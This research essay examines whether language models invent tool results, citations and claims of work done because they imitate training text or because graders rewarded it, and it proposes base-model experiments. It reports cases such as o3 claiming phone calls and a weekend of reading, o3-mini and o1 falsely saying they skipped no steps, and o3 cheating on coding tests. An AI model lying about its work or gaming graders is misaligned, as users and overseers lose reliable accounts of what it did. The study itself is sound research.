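Commentators on AI alignment argued about o3's claims soon after its release. Some of the reported claims were absurd. The model said it had made several phone calls within eight seconds when asked about a café's oatmeal, and it listed private chats when asked for the sources of a statistic about scholarships. It also told people it had spent a weekend reading something.

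One commentator argued that the weekend claim is the kind of improvisation expected from a base model. In the commentator's view, the claim is too obviously false to convince anybody, and it would be pointless even if it did, since no user is happier to learn that an answer took a weekend instead of 36 seconds. The commentator added that a human given the same task might make the claim in good faith, but conceded that the claims about the laptop and the phone calls are less clearly pointless.

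By contrast, another commentator argued that this is exactly the behaviour one would expect from a model that had successfully exploited rubrics applied by a model grader. The commentator noted that o3 also cheated openly on programming tasks, where its own comments even included the phrase "the cheating way".

Reward depends on what a grader accepted during training, so the first premise, that nobody would believe the claims, is about the wrong audience. A grader with a rubric about thoroughness might give credit for a claim to have spent a weekend reading, or overlook it. The grader would have to be careless, though, because a language model asked directly would answer that o3 can't spend a weekend reading.

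The premise that the claims are pointless is stronger. Training reinforces everything the model wrote in a high-scoring attempt, so a pointless phrase can spread by accident. But a phrase unrelated to the score will appear in bad attempts about as often as in good ones, and over many updates these effects should roughly cancel out. A phrase needs some link with success to become much more common. The weekend claim has no obvious link, but an invented tool result does because it supplies the number needed for the answer, so the premise doesn't apply to tool results.

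The third premise is that a human might say the same thing. This doesn't favor either explanation, because a model trained on human text writes human-sounding things whether or not reward then selects for them. The premise also doesn't apply to tool observations that the model writes itself, because a model improvising them would be imitating software output rather than a person.

The reward explanation depends on what o3's graders rewarded, which no outsider knows. Without that information, the explanation is too flexible, because one can imagine a careless grader who would reward almost any behaviour. o3's cheating on programming tasks is evidence that reward shaped it in undesirable ways. But cheating to pass a test directly affects the score, while claiming to have read for a weekend has no such direct connection.

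Both sides may well be right about different claims. Improvisation better explains the weekend, and reward plausibly explains why o3 so readily claimed to have done work the user had asked for. The output of one finished model can't settle the dispute any further.

### When the reasoning admits it

Reasoning models sometimes provide better evidence because they write out a chain of thought before the answer. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to follow each step exactly in a short program that factorises 6,340,427, and then to report whether it had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so the program has to try well over a thousand divisors. A comment in the code wrongly implied that the number was prime.

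In Halstead and Westover's example, the summary of the model's reasoning shows it checking a few divisors, settling on "prime", and recognising that it had skipped steps. The model then told the user that it had skipped none. Halstead and Westover say they chose this example because it was blatant, but that the prompt often produces the same false assurance.

They trace it to *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about a written policy. The model is first fine-tuned on examples of such reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores the answer without access to the chain of thought. The reward model can't detect whether the model followed the steps, so, other things being equal, falsely claiming to have followed them scores higher than admitting the model didn't. The same would apply to a false claim of having run a tool,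 if the reward model received only the answer.

Halstead and Westover then compared two earlier models, o1-preview and o1, because OpenAI had left this reinforcement learning stage out of o1-preview's training. They sampled about 30 answers per prompt from each model. "Neither" includes answers that made no claim about the process and runs that hit a usage limit.

| Prompt | o1-preview: admitted / false claim / neither | o1: admitted / false claim / neither |
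|---|---|---|
| Strong hint that the number is prime | 19 / 3 / 9 | 0 / 9 / 21 |
| Strong hint, clearer final question | 19 / 9 / 2 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| Weaker hint, different final question | 11 / 12 / 7 | 1 / 26 / 3 |
| No hint, same final question as the row above | 3 / 15 / 12 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| No hint, answer in two labelled parts | 8 / 22 / 0 | 2 / 28 / 0 |

In total, o1-preview made a false claim in 61 of 151 answers and o1 in 123 of 150. (The percentages in the post's text, 6.7% and 27%, don't match its table.) This rise from 40% to 82% fits the idea that reward amplified the behaviour. But Halstead and Westover acknowledge that the two models may also differ in other training, so the comparison can't show which training stage caused the rise.

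Forty per cent is also a lot for o1-preview, which wasn't trained with deliberative alignment, so that training can't be the whole explanation. The figure doesn't measure imitation alone, though, because o1-preview had been through other reinforcement learning. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes another case from o1-preview. OpenAI's researchers asked it for a brownie recipe with online references. The model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it couldn't open web pages, but it didn't tell the user.

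The results with hints are also a problem for the theory. Halstead and Westover argue that a false claim earns the most reward when the model is confident that the proper procedure would have given the same answer, so a hint that the number is prime should produce more false claims. They saw this in o3-mini. But in the two rows of the table that share a final question, removing the hint raised the number of false claims from 12 to 15 in o1-preview and from 26 to 30 in o1. These increases are small, but the theory predicts decreases.

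They also offer other explanations. The model might not apply its honesty rule to this situation, or it might treat a request to try some 2,500 factors by hand as so absurd that it amounts to an invitation to pretend. They predict that more training compute under this method will lead to more false claims. GPT-5's lower rates count somewhat against the simple version of that prediction, although OpenAI had changed the rewards by then.

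Even when a model fully admits the fabrication in its trace, the trace shows only that the model had produced the truth before it wrote the false answer, not how it acquired the habit. A base model can imitate a character who knows the truth and conceals it, because fiction and forums contain many such characters.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a reason to be careful about reading intent into such cases. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, the right answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The researchers suspected a deliberate lie because internal features related to deception were active. Tracing the computation showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result overrode the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had written the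 wrong report. The immediate cause of the misreport was therefore the model's own earlier calculation, not an incentive or a copied transcript.

Mentions of graders in a trace are weak evidence as well. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is rewarded or graded as capabilities-focused reinforcement learning went on. The increase appeared in games and several kinds of tests. If such reasoning becomes more common everywhere, it will sometimes appear next to an invented result by chance.

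### Where the two explanations predict different things

Reward can create the habit of writing observations or amplify an existing one, so the table has a column for each case. Its predictions are inferences from the mechanisms described so far. If the reward merely fails to penalise the habit, the predictions are the same as for imitation alone.

| What to check | Imitation alone | Reward creates the habit | Reward amplifies an inherited habit | Do the predictions differ? |
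|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, nothing stops generation | Run-ons occur | Practically none | Run-ons occur | Only creation differs |
| After supervised fine-tuning that teaches stopping | Fewer run-ons | Practically none | Fewer run-ons | **Same** for imitation and amplification |
| After reinforcement learning | No rise | Rise from near zero | Rise from the inherited rate | Yes |
| Format of the call | Most run-ons in formats that resemble public transcripts | Most in the formats used during reinforcement learning | Rise concentrated in the formats used during reinforcement learning | Yes, if the formats are different |
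| Whether the training grader could check the result | No effect | More run-ons where it couldn't | Larger rise where it couldn't | Yes |
| Whether invented results favour success | Usually, with some errors and empty pages | Nearly always | Nearly always | **Mostly the same**, and only invented failures help |
| Whether the invented text looks realistic | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Same** |
| What the reasoning trace contains | Usually treats the result as real | May mention the score or plan a false claim | Either | Weakly |

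A base-model test can thus refute creation, but choosing between imitation and amplification takes the before-and-after comparison described earlier.

The row about the grader would be the most informative for a developer, who could train two copies of one model on the same tasks. The first copy's grader would receive only the final answer, and the second copy's grader would also receive the harness's log of which tools ran. If run-ons rose only in the first copy, reward would be the cause of the rise. Some tasks would need broken or slow tools, because with reliable tools both graders should push the rate of run-ons down.

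A tool error that the model made up points towards imitation only if training rewards impressive answers. If the developer rewards the model for admitting failure, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, making up an error is an easy way to earn that reward.

Anthropic has documented a case in which training transcripts made a model invent part of its context. Its researchers had published a study in which fictional instructions tell the assistant to favour a company called Jones Foods and play down animal welfare concerns. When Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 a question about animal welfare and a scratchpad tag from that study, the model sometimes referred to the Jones Foods instructions as if it had received them. Anthropic believes the model had trained on many of the study's published dialogues.

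This matches the imitation column well. A familiar format led the model to write text that belonged in someone else's turn, and there is no obvious reward for doing so. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally did the same, but it rejected the instructions it had invented instead of following them. The behaviour was much rarer in the final version, although Anthropic had done nothing to target it. On the same prompt, a tool that describes the model's internal activations in words still produced "Jones Foods", even when the answer mentioned nothing like it. Later training had apparently suppressed the habit without removing the association behind it. However, the invented text was an instruction, not a tool's output.

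Recent user reports are closer to the case of a model writing its own tool output. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an unofficial page that collects bug reports about Anthropic's coding agent, describes the model reporting tool output that no tool produced. In one report, this happened when the software had cancelled part of a batch of parallel calls or the batch appeared empty, and the model also invented an instruction from the user. Another describes results that appeared before the parallel tasks had finished. The made-up tool output fits the reward explanation as well as imitation, because it lets the work continue. Imitation explains the made-up instruction more easily than reward does, since a user's turn can also come next in a transcript. These are user complaints, though, without a rate or a controlled comparison.

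## How to test a base model for self-written observations

If a base model, which has had no training on reward, writes an observation after a tool call, reward isn't necessary for the behaviour. This would establish the weak form of the imitation hypothesis but not the strong form, because reward could still contribute to the behaviour in the released model.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The base model may never have learned the pattern, or the prompt may have been so unfamiliar that the model produced nothing like a tool call.

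Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, came close to running this test while studying something else. They used 14 base models as agents on three benchmarks and compared the number of tasks each could solve, in up to 128 attempts, with the number its post-trained version could solve. They explain that a base model has no special token for the end of its turn, so without a guard it would keep writing and eventually invent the environment's response. They therefore stop generation where the model begins the tool's section, which, like ReAct's stop string, keeps any invented response out of the log. They give this explanation as the reason for a design choice, not as a measured result, but they have published their code, and much of the test would consist of removing the guards.

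### Checkpoints, tasks and formats

The test needs a checkpoint series, such as the one Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3. The series splits into branches after the base model, and the Instruct branch is the one to use because its fine-tuning data include function calls. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which reuses part of the same training pipeline, describes the Think branch's lack of advanced tool use as a known limitation. The Allen Institute's earlier Tülu 3 also has a checkpoint after each post-training stage, but it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta hasn't published. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for invented citations, following them from base models to finished ones.

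Olmo 3's reinforcement learning prompts have no tool-use category, so that stage is very unlikely to have rewarded invented tool results. This doesn't matter for the base model, but a rise in run-ons at Olmo 3's last stage would need an explanation other than reward. A model family whose reinforcement learning included tools would allow a fairer test of the reward explanation.

The researcher writes, say, 200 tasks that each need one lookup and that the model can't answer from memory, such as finding the library's closing time on Friday. The researcher then writes each task in four formats.

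| Format | How the prompt ends | What counts as an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter session | `>>> hours("Harwick library", "Friday")` | A line of output, such as `'9:00–17:00'` |
| ReAct | `Action: search[Harwick library Friday hours]` | "Observation:" with text after it |
| Native tool template | A `search` call in the model family's own structure | The tool's label, or no label, and then a result |
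| Invented format | `ASK search / Harwick library Friday hours` | "GOT" with text after it |

The interpreter session is a check on the set-up. Any base model trained on code has seen many such sessions, so if it writes no output here, a low rate in the other formats means little.

For ReAct, the researcher can describe the tools and the "Action:" line without using the word "Observation". If the model still writes that exact word after the call, it must have learned it in training, because the word isn't in the context. This test doesn't work for the invented format, since the model won't write "GOT" unless the prompt mentions it. Run-ons in the invented format would suggest that the model has a general expectation that replies follow requests, aided by the description in the prompt. A much higher rate in ReAct would make it more likely that the model is reproducing real transcripts.

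Each prompt also needs two versions. In the first, the prompt ends before the call and the model writes the call itself. This is closer to real use, but the checkpoints will produce different numbers of valid calls, and a weak base model may produce only the easy ones. In the second, the researcher supplies the call, as in the table, and the model writes only what follows. Every checkpoint is then tested at the same 200 positions, but it continues from calls it didn't choose, which could affect the results. Similar rates in both versions would largely remove that concern.

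The researcher then removes every stop string and samples a completion for each prompt. An end-of-call token counts as stopping, because a working harness would take over there. It is still useful to let the sampler continue past the token and record the rest separately, since a user would get this text if the harness failed to take over.

### The run-on rate and two probabilities

For one checkpoint and one format, let $C$ be the number of completed calls and $R$ the number after which the next thing the model writes, apart from blank space, is an observation. The run-on rate is

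$$r = \frac{R}{C}$$

With supplied calls and one sample per prompt, $C$ is simply the number of prompts.

A call doesn't count towards $R$ if, before writing an observation, the model emits an ending token, answers the user, makes a second call or starts a new user message. Each of these outcomes needs its own count, as does a label with nothing after it. A text search will find most observations, but a human reader has to find results that have no label, and shouldn't know which checkpoint produced the text.

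Sampling can miss rare run-ons, so it helps to look at the model's probabilities as well. Let $x$ be the prompt, $c$ the call and $h_1, \dots, h_m$ the tokens of the tool's label. Let $E$ be the set of tokens that end a call, a turn or a document. The two measures are

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P_M(h_j \mid x, c, h_1, \dots, h_{j-1}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{end}} = \sum_{e \in E} P_M(e \mid x, c)$$

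$p_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the model writes the whole observation label directly after the tool call, and $p_{\text{end}}$ is the probability that it stops there. Their log ratio, $\log(p_{\text{obs}} / p_{\text{end}})$, is positive when the label is more likely than stopping.

Suppose that after a ReAct call the base model gives the label a probability of 0.30 and the ending tokens 0.02. The label is 15 times as likely, and the log ratio is 2.7. If the probabilities after supervised fine-tuning are 0.004 and 0.97, the log ratio is −5.5. At that checkpoint, 200 samples would average fewer than one run-on, so sampling alone couldn't distinguish this model from one that never runs on.

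Tokenisation can distort these numbers. In many vocabularies, a closing bracket and the line break after it form a single token, so a prompt that ends between the two leaves the model in a position that is rare in its training data. The prompt should therefore end where the tokeniser would end a token, and $p_{\text{obs}}$ should sum the probabilities of the common variants, such as one or two line breaks before the label. Labels also differ in length and familiarity, so comparing stages within one format is safer than comparing formats. Interpreter output has no label, so only the sampled rate can be used for that format.

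*IQuest-Q1* uses a related measure, bits-per-byte on held-out agent trajectories. It is lower when a model predicts the trajectories better, and computing it requires no generation. But it averages over a whole trajectory, and the handover after a call is only a token or two. Singhal and colleagues also found that a base model's bits-per-byte didn't reliably predict results after post-training. A high $p_{\text{obs}}$ in a base model likewise shouldn't be taken as a forecast for the released model.

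Neither measure captures how convincing the invented result is. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on actions alone makes a model worse at predicting terminal output. Recording the probability the model assigns to a real observation, given its label, would help distinguish a model that has stopped writing observations from one that still writes them but less convincingly.

The main difficulty with $p_{\text{end}}$ is that a base model may not have been trained on the ending token. Ettinger and colleagues included chat-formatting tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training data in one experiment. The resulting model emitted these tokens whenever it answered, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When they kept the template but replaced the special tokens with ordinary text, the score was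 46.02. They left the tokens out of the final mid-training data, so the Olmo 3 base model was not trained on them. It presumably gives them a low probability for that reason, which is not evidence of whether it tends to stop or continue.

For a base model like this, only the end-of-document token is informative. The researcher can check that token by also measuring $p_{\text{end}}$ after a finished answer. If $p_{\text{end}}$ is low there too, a low value after a call is uninformative, and the researcher has to interpret $p_{\text{obs}}$ without it.

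### Prompting a base model and a finished model

Oh and colleagues send their base models plain text and their post-trained models the chat template they were trained on. To measure how much the format matters, they ran eight pairs of models with both formats. These are the average success rates for a single attempt on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

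| | Chat template and native tool calls | Plain-text harness |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| Post-trained models | 42.8% | 16.3% |

Six of the eight base models scored zero with the chat template. The whole 5.6% comes from the other two, both Qwen3.5 base models, which already write valid native calls. For the six, a low run-on rate in the native template could mean only that they made no proper calls. The table also shows why a base model in plain text shouldn't be compared with a finished model in its chat template, since both the weights and the prompt differ. Every checkpoint should be tested in every format, and the main comparison should stay within one format. The finished model's rate in its own template is still worth reporting separately, because people use the model that way.

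Oh and colleagues' plain-text prompt is a good starting point. It lists the tools as Python functions and asks for calls in JSON, the formats that base models most reliably read and wrote, respectively. It contains no solved example tasks. Two of its other features would need to change.

The prompt instructs the model to stop after the call and adds that the result will appear under "### Tool Output". A model that then writes this heading may have copied it from the instructions. A second version of the prompt should leave out the heading, and a third should leave out the instruction to stop. Comparing the versions would show how much the wording affects how often the model continues past the call.

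Second, real tool results accumulate in the context as the agent works. By its second call, the model has already seen a call followed by a result, which is an example of the pattern being tested. Only the first call in each session has no such example before it.

All three of Oh and colleagues' stop strings also have to be removed. Two end generation at the headings for the tool and the user. The third ends it as soon as the model closes its first block of calls, so leaving it in would hide nearly every run-on. They say that well-behaved models already stop at that point, and that the string guards against a rare fault in which a model repeats the same block until it reaches the token limit. If this is true of most base models, run-ons may be rarer under such a prompt than the imitation hypothesis suggests. But they also say that an unguarded base model would eventually invent the environment's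 response, which seems slightly at odds with this. Counting the run-ons would show which behavior is more typical.

A base model is only continuing a document, so writing the tool's reply isn't a failure on its part. Its run-on rate is therefore evidence about where a released model's habit could have come from, not a rate of misbehaviour.

Base models can also complete agent tasks. In plain text, the base version of Google's gemma-4-31B solved 32.8% of the leaderboard tasks on a single attempt and 86.5% at least once in 32 attempts, using real tool results. A researcher could select the tasks that a base model completes in this way and then remove the stop strings for the first call only. If the model ran on past that call, the result would be much closer to the failure in deployed agents than a continued notebook is. The researcher could also present the same call once as part of a published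 log and once as a live session in which the model must wait for the tool. A large difference between the two run-on rates would show that the document's framing accounts for part of the rate.

The remaining settings should be the same for every checkpoint. Oh and colleagues used the same sampling settings for base and post-trained models within each benchmark (a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7) and turned off the optional thinking mode. For run-ons, a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens is better, because the sampled rate then reflects the model's probabilities.

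### Agent transcripts in mid-training

Reward may have influenced many recent base models indirectly, because their mid-training data include transcripts written by models that had been through reinforcement learning.

Suppose reward has taught a teacher model to write its own search results after 3% of its calls. A developer then mid-trains a new model on a million of the teacher's trajectories. Each invented result is part of the teacher's turn, so a loss mask that excludes tool responses doesn't exclude it, and the new model learns to write such results too. A test on the new base model would still show that imitation is enough to pass on the behavior, but not that the behavior can arise without reward.

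The open data reports show that developers use such transcripts, but not how often the transcripts contain invented results. In the mid-training recipe from Singhal and colleagues, agent transcripts make up 10% of the tokens, or about 50 billion in the longest run, and some come from earlier teacher models. The team saved its best trajectories for supervised fine-tuning, so the base model learns from the weaker ones. A complete transcript with well-formed calls and one invented result could presumably pass the team's filters.

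This recipe is fairly common. Singhal and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models with a mid-training stage of agentic, long-context data. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open 20-billion-token collection for teaching general tool use. About 1.8 billion tokens are agent trajectories, many written by GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The collection uses a plain chat format without control tokens, so it can't teach a model to emit a special token at the end of a call.

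As baselines for their own method in *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mid-trained Qwen3-14B-Base on raw trajectories with and without a loss mask on everything the agent didn't write, using the same token budget. The mask also covers system prompts and user messages, but neither model has had reinforcement learning since the shared base, so a difference in their run-on rates would show what training on text the agent didn't write adds.

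Some checkpoints avoid the problem better than others.

| Checkpoint | Agent transcripts in its data | Drawback for this test |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | None in the published description | Later stages have little to do with tool calls |
| Olmo 3 after pretraining (Stage 1) | No dedicated source | Weak at code and maths |
| Olmo 3 after mid-training (Stage 2) or long-context training (Stage 3) | No dedicated source | Includes reasoning written by reward-trained models |
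| Nemotron after the mid-training by Singhal and colleagues | 10% of mid-training tokens | Reward may have shaped the transcripts |
| Qwen3.5 base | Unknown, but it already writes native calls | The source of any habit would be unclear |

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, describes OLMo 2's mid-training mix as six domains, grouped into a high-quality subset and a maths mix. The high-quality subset includes FLAN, a collection of instruction data.

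Ettinger and colleagues list every source in Olmo 3's mid-training mix, and none is a collection of agent transcripts. Jiang and colleagues also mark the mix as having no agent trajectories in a comparison table. But about 8% of the mix consists of reasoning traces, many of them from models such as QwQ and Gemini that have very likely been through reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 could learn from these traces to make claims like "I checked this in Python", which makes the mid-training checkpoint less suitable for testing narrated results. Long-context training doesn't fix this, because about two thirds of its tokens come from the same mix.

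The Stage 1 checkpoint is therefore the best choice within Olmo 3, although it is weaker at code and maths than the checkpoint after mid-training (Stage 2). The 7B version scores 19.8 on the team's code benchmarks after Stage 1 and 31.9 after Stage 2, and its maths score rises from 23.5 to 59.8. This weakness matters less if the tester supplies the tool calls. Testing both checkpoints would also show whether the mid-training data change how often the model writes its own observations.

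Even Stage 1 includes some chatbot answers and agent logs, because people have posted them on recent web pages. A stricter test could use EleutherAI's Pythia models, which were trained on a text collection published at the end of 2020, before ReAct and the first widely used chatbots. Pythia can't have learned the word "Observation" from agent transcripts, so the interpreter session would be the informative format. This test would show whether old documents are enough to teach a model that output follows a request, but not whether the pattern carries over to modern tool calls.

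Researchers can also search OLMo 2's training data for the source of an invented result. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and its training data, which for the 32B Instruct model includes 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages. If an invented result shares long passages with old terminal logs, those logs are a likely source. A lack of matches is only weak evidence against imitation, because a model can learn the form of a search result without copying any particular one.

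### An invented example with four stages

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a researcher runs the ReAct version with supplied calls on 200 prompts, using a base model with no agent transcripts in its training data.

| Stage | Run-ons in 200 prompts | Run-on rate | Change from the stage before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 124 | 62% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 18 | 9% | −53 points (−61 to −45) |
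| After preference training | 16 | 8% | −1 point (−6 to +4) |
| After reinforcement learning | 42 | 21% | +13 points (+6 to +20) |

The interval for the last change comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions, treating the samples as independent:

$$0.13 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{200} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{200}} \;\approx\; 0.13 \pm 0.068$$

Since both checkpoints were tested on the same prompts, a paired calculation is more appropriate and often gives a narrower interval. Suppose the output changed from stopping to running on for 30 prompts and changed the other way for 4. The difference is still 26 out of 200, or 13 points, but the interval is now about 8 to 18 points.

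Either way, the rise is too large to be due to chance in sampling. But the interval covers only the choice of prompts and the randomness of sampling, not variation between training runs, which can't be measured with one checkpoint per stage. A second reinforcement learning run from the same checkpoint, with a different random seed, might have ended at 12% or 30%.

The 62% rate supports the weak form of the imitation hypothesis. The base model writes observations after most calls, even though it was not trained with reward and, as far as its data report shows, saw no transcripts from reward-trained agents. The drop to 9% shows that supervised fine-tuning largely teaches the model to stop writing them in this format. These results don't support any conclusion about preference training.

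The last rise matches the prediction that reward would amplify an inherited habit, but it doesn't establish that the reward favoured invented results. Reinforcement learning changes a model in many ways at once, and as a side effect it might have weakened what the model had learned about stopping, letting it drift back towards its earlier behaviour. This is quite possible, since the final 21% is still far below the base model's 62%.

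Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can change a model even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable reward signals, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. The review also gives other explanations, including that the model had seen the benchmark before, and leaves the question open. If the first explanation is right, run-ons could become more common in the same way, even if they don't increase the reward.

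The direction of the change can also depend on the reward. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B used code less often in its reasoning on logic puzzles after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, while random rewards and rewards for formatting had no significant effect. The Llama model in the study almost never used code, before or after training. So an inherited habit may become less common under some rewards but not others, and the 13-point rise applies only to the reward in the example.

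The strong form of the hypothesis also remains undecided. The final 21 points can't be split into 8 from imitation and 13 from reward, because the 13-point rise may itself have depended on imitation. If the model had not inherited the 8% and still run on occasionally, reinforcement learning might have had nothing to reward, and there might have been no rise at all.

Suppose the four rates had been 1%, 1%, 1% and 21%. The final model would have the same rate as before, but the jump from 1% to 21% would suggest that the habit came from reinforcement learning. With 2 run-ons in 200 prompts, the base model's true rate is probably below 4%. If the same base model wrote output after nearly every line in the interpreter format, the set-up was working, and what the model had learned from old documents didn't carry over to ReAct calls. That would count against the imitation hypothesis for this model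 and the ReAct format.

Even at a rate of 1%, a reinforcement learning run with 50,000 tool calls would contain about 500 run-ons, which is plenty for a faulty reward to reinforce. The base model's $p_{\text{obs}}$ would help show whether the habit was inherited. If it were around 0.01, reward could have amplified a rare inherited habit. If it were closer to one in a million, the model would almost certainly have had to pick up the habit during reinforcement learning, and reward would be the more likely cause.

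## Experiments across training stages and on the training itself

No published study seems to have counted self-written observations in one model before and after each stage of its training. The closest experiments measure related behaviours, such as calling nonexistent tools or citing nonexistent papers.

Results on tool calls are mixed. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that tool hallucination became more common during reinforcement learning, even when the model trained only on GSM8K maths problems, without tools. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains that the benchmark behind this result consists of questions for which the model has no tool, or only an irrelevant one, so it should decline. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that invalid tool calls fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after reinforcement learning. But the system also listed the valid tools in every prompt and checked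 each tool name before running anything, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports fewer invented calls after a little preference training, and comparable performance from reinforcement learning. None of these results concerns what a model writes after a valid call.

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the tool's side of the transcript with a reward. The prompt tells the model to write a search query and then write the top search results itself, and the reward depends on the final answer and the format. Self-written results can help the model answer correctly because it already knows many of the facts, so a grader that checks only answers can reward them. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts for 87.2% of the questions in Bamboogle, a set that requires combining facts. Because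 the prompt asks for self-written results, the experiment can't show whether reward would produce them unprompted. It would be useful to give these models a real search engine and count how often they still write the results themselves.

### Fake citations from base model to final release

Naboulsi's study of fake citations comes closest to the comparison needed to test the imitation hypothesis, because it follows the same models from base to final release. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

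The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known work, 100 concern real but little-cited work, and 100 have no correct citation. Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a long answer but did not mention citations.

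The first analysis used 43,200 answers from twelve checkpoints, four each from Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

For real but little-cited work, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. Most of the rise came during SFT. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base model's after SFT, about 17 times after preference training, and still about 17 times after the final stage. SFT uses no reward, so reward in these models' own training can't have caused the largest increase, although models trained on reward may have written some of the SFT examples.

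The base rate is low partly because base models rarely cite anything.

| Answers with at least one citation | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for real but little-cited work. A model can't recall such work much better than work that doesn't exist, so comparing the two was meant to hold ability roughly constant while changing what an honest answer looks like. The prediction failed. The rise per stage was only slightly steeper than for well-known work (an odds ratio of 1.09, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.21). With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more checkpoints raised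 that chance to 83%, and the odds ratio fell to 0.93.

This failure is weaker evidence against reward as a cause than it might seem. A grader that gave credit for citations without checking them would do so on every question, producing a broad rise like the one Naboulsi found.

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while leaving the models alone.

| Estimated fabrication rate, twelve checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change |
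|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. In post-trained models, requesting citations also led to 28.4 points more fabrication than requesting a long answer, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

With fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points, but the fall in base models nearly disappeared because of one new checkpoint, the Qwen2.5-72B base model. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt requested citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but one possibility is that the model's pretraining data included many chat-style answers, which would also make it a poor base model for a run-on test.

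To see what a careless grader might reward, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number and format of citations. It preferred the final OLMo 2 release to the base model in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The model's preference therefore depended mostly on the number of citations. The same might be true of the real training reward, but the experiment can't establish that.

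The absolute rates depend on a language-model judge that searched the web for each doubtful citation. When tested on 150 citations that one person had labelled by hand, the judge identified 78% of the fakes. It also became more likely to call citations fake partway through the study, though Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. Without a later correction for citations that an automatic check had wrongly accepted as real, the 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points. That is still large, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than the exact rates.

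Naboulsi asks whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking and answers "possibly, but not proven", because the study compared finished checkpoints and never changed the reward.

### Why following instructions could give the same result

A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply two citations when a user asks for two. If it has no database and can't remember suitable papers, it can only comply by inventing them. Base models are worse at following instructions, so they more often write something else. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore lead to fake citations even if the training never rewards them.

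When the prompt welcomed uncertainty, 31.9% of answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% for the neutral prompt. This drop fits this explanation, but a model whose training had rewarded citations could also cite less when given such a prompt, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Better instruction-following should produce more fake citations but usually fewer self-written tool observations. A user who asks for citations wants the assistant to write them, whereas for a search the assistant is instructed to make the call and wait for the tool's result. The exception for observations is a prompt like LangChain's, which includes the observation in the format the model has to complete.

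Naboulsi's rise from 4.8% to 56.7% is therefore a poor guide to how run-on rates would change. The imitation hypothesis predicts that run-on rates fall at SFT, and such a fall would not contradict Naboulsi's results.

Self-written observations are also much easier to check than citations, because the harness's log shows whether a tool ran. Checking a citation can depend on a paywalled journal or an incomplete legal database.

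### Changing the starting probability

If run-ons increased after reinforcement learning, we would still need to know how much of the behaviour the model had inherited from earlier training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied this question by varying how often a model produced a behaviour before reinforcement learning began.

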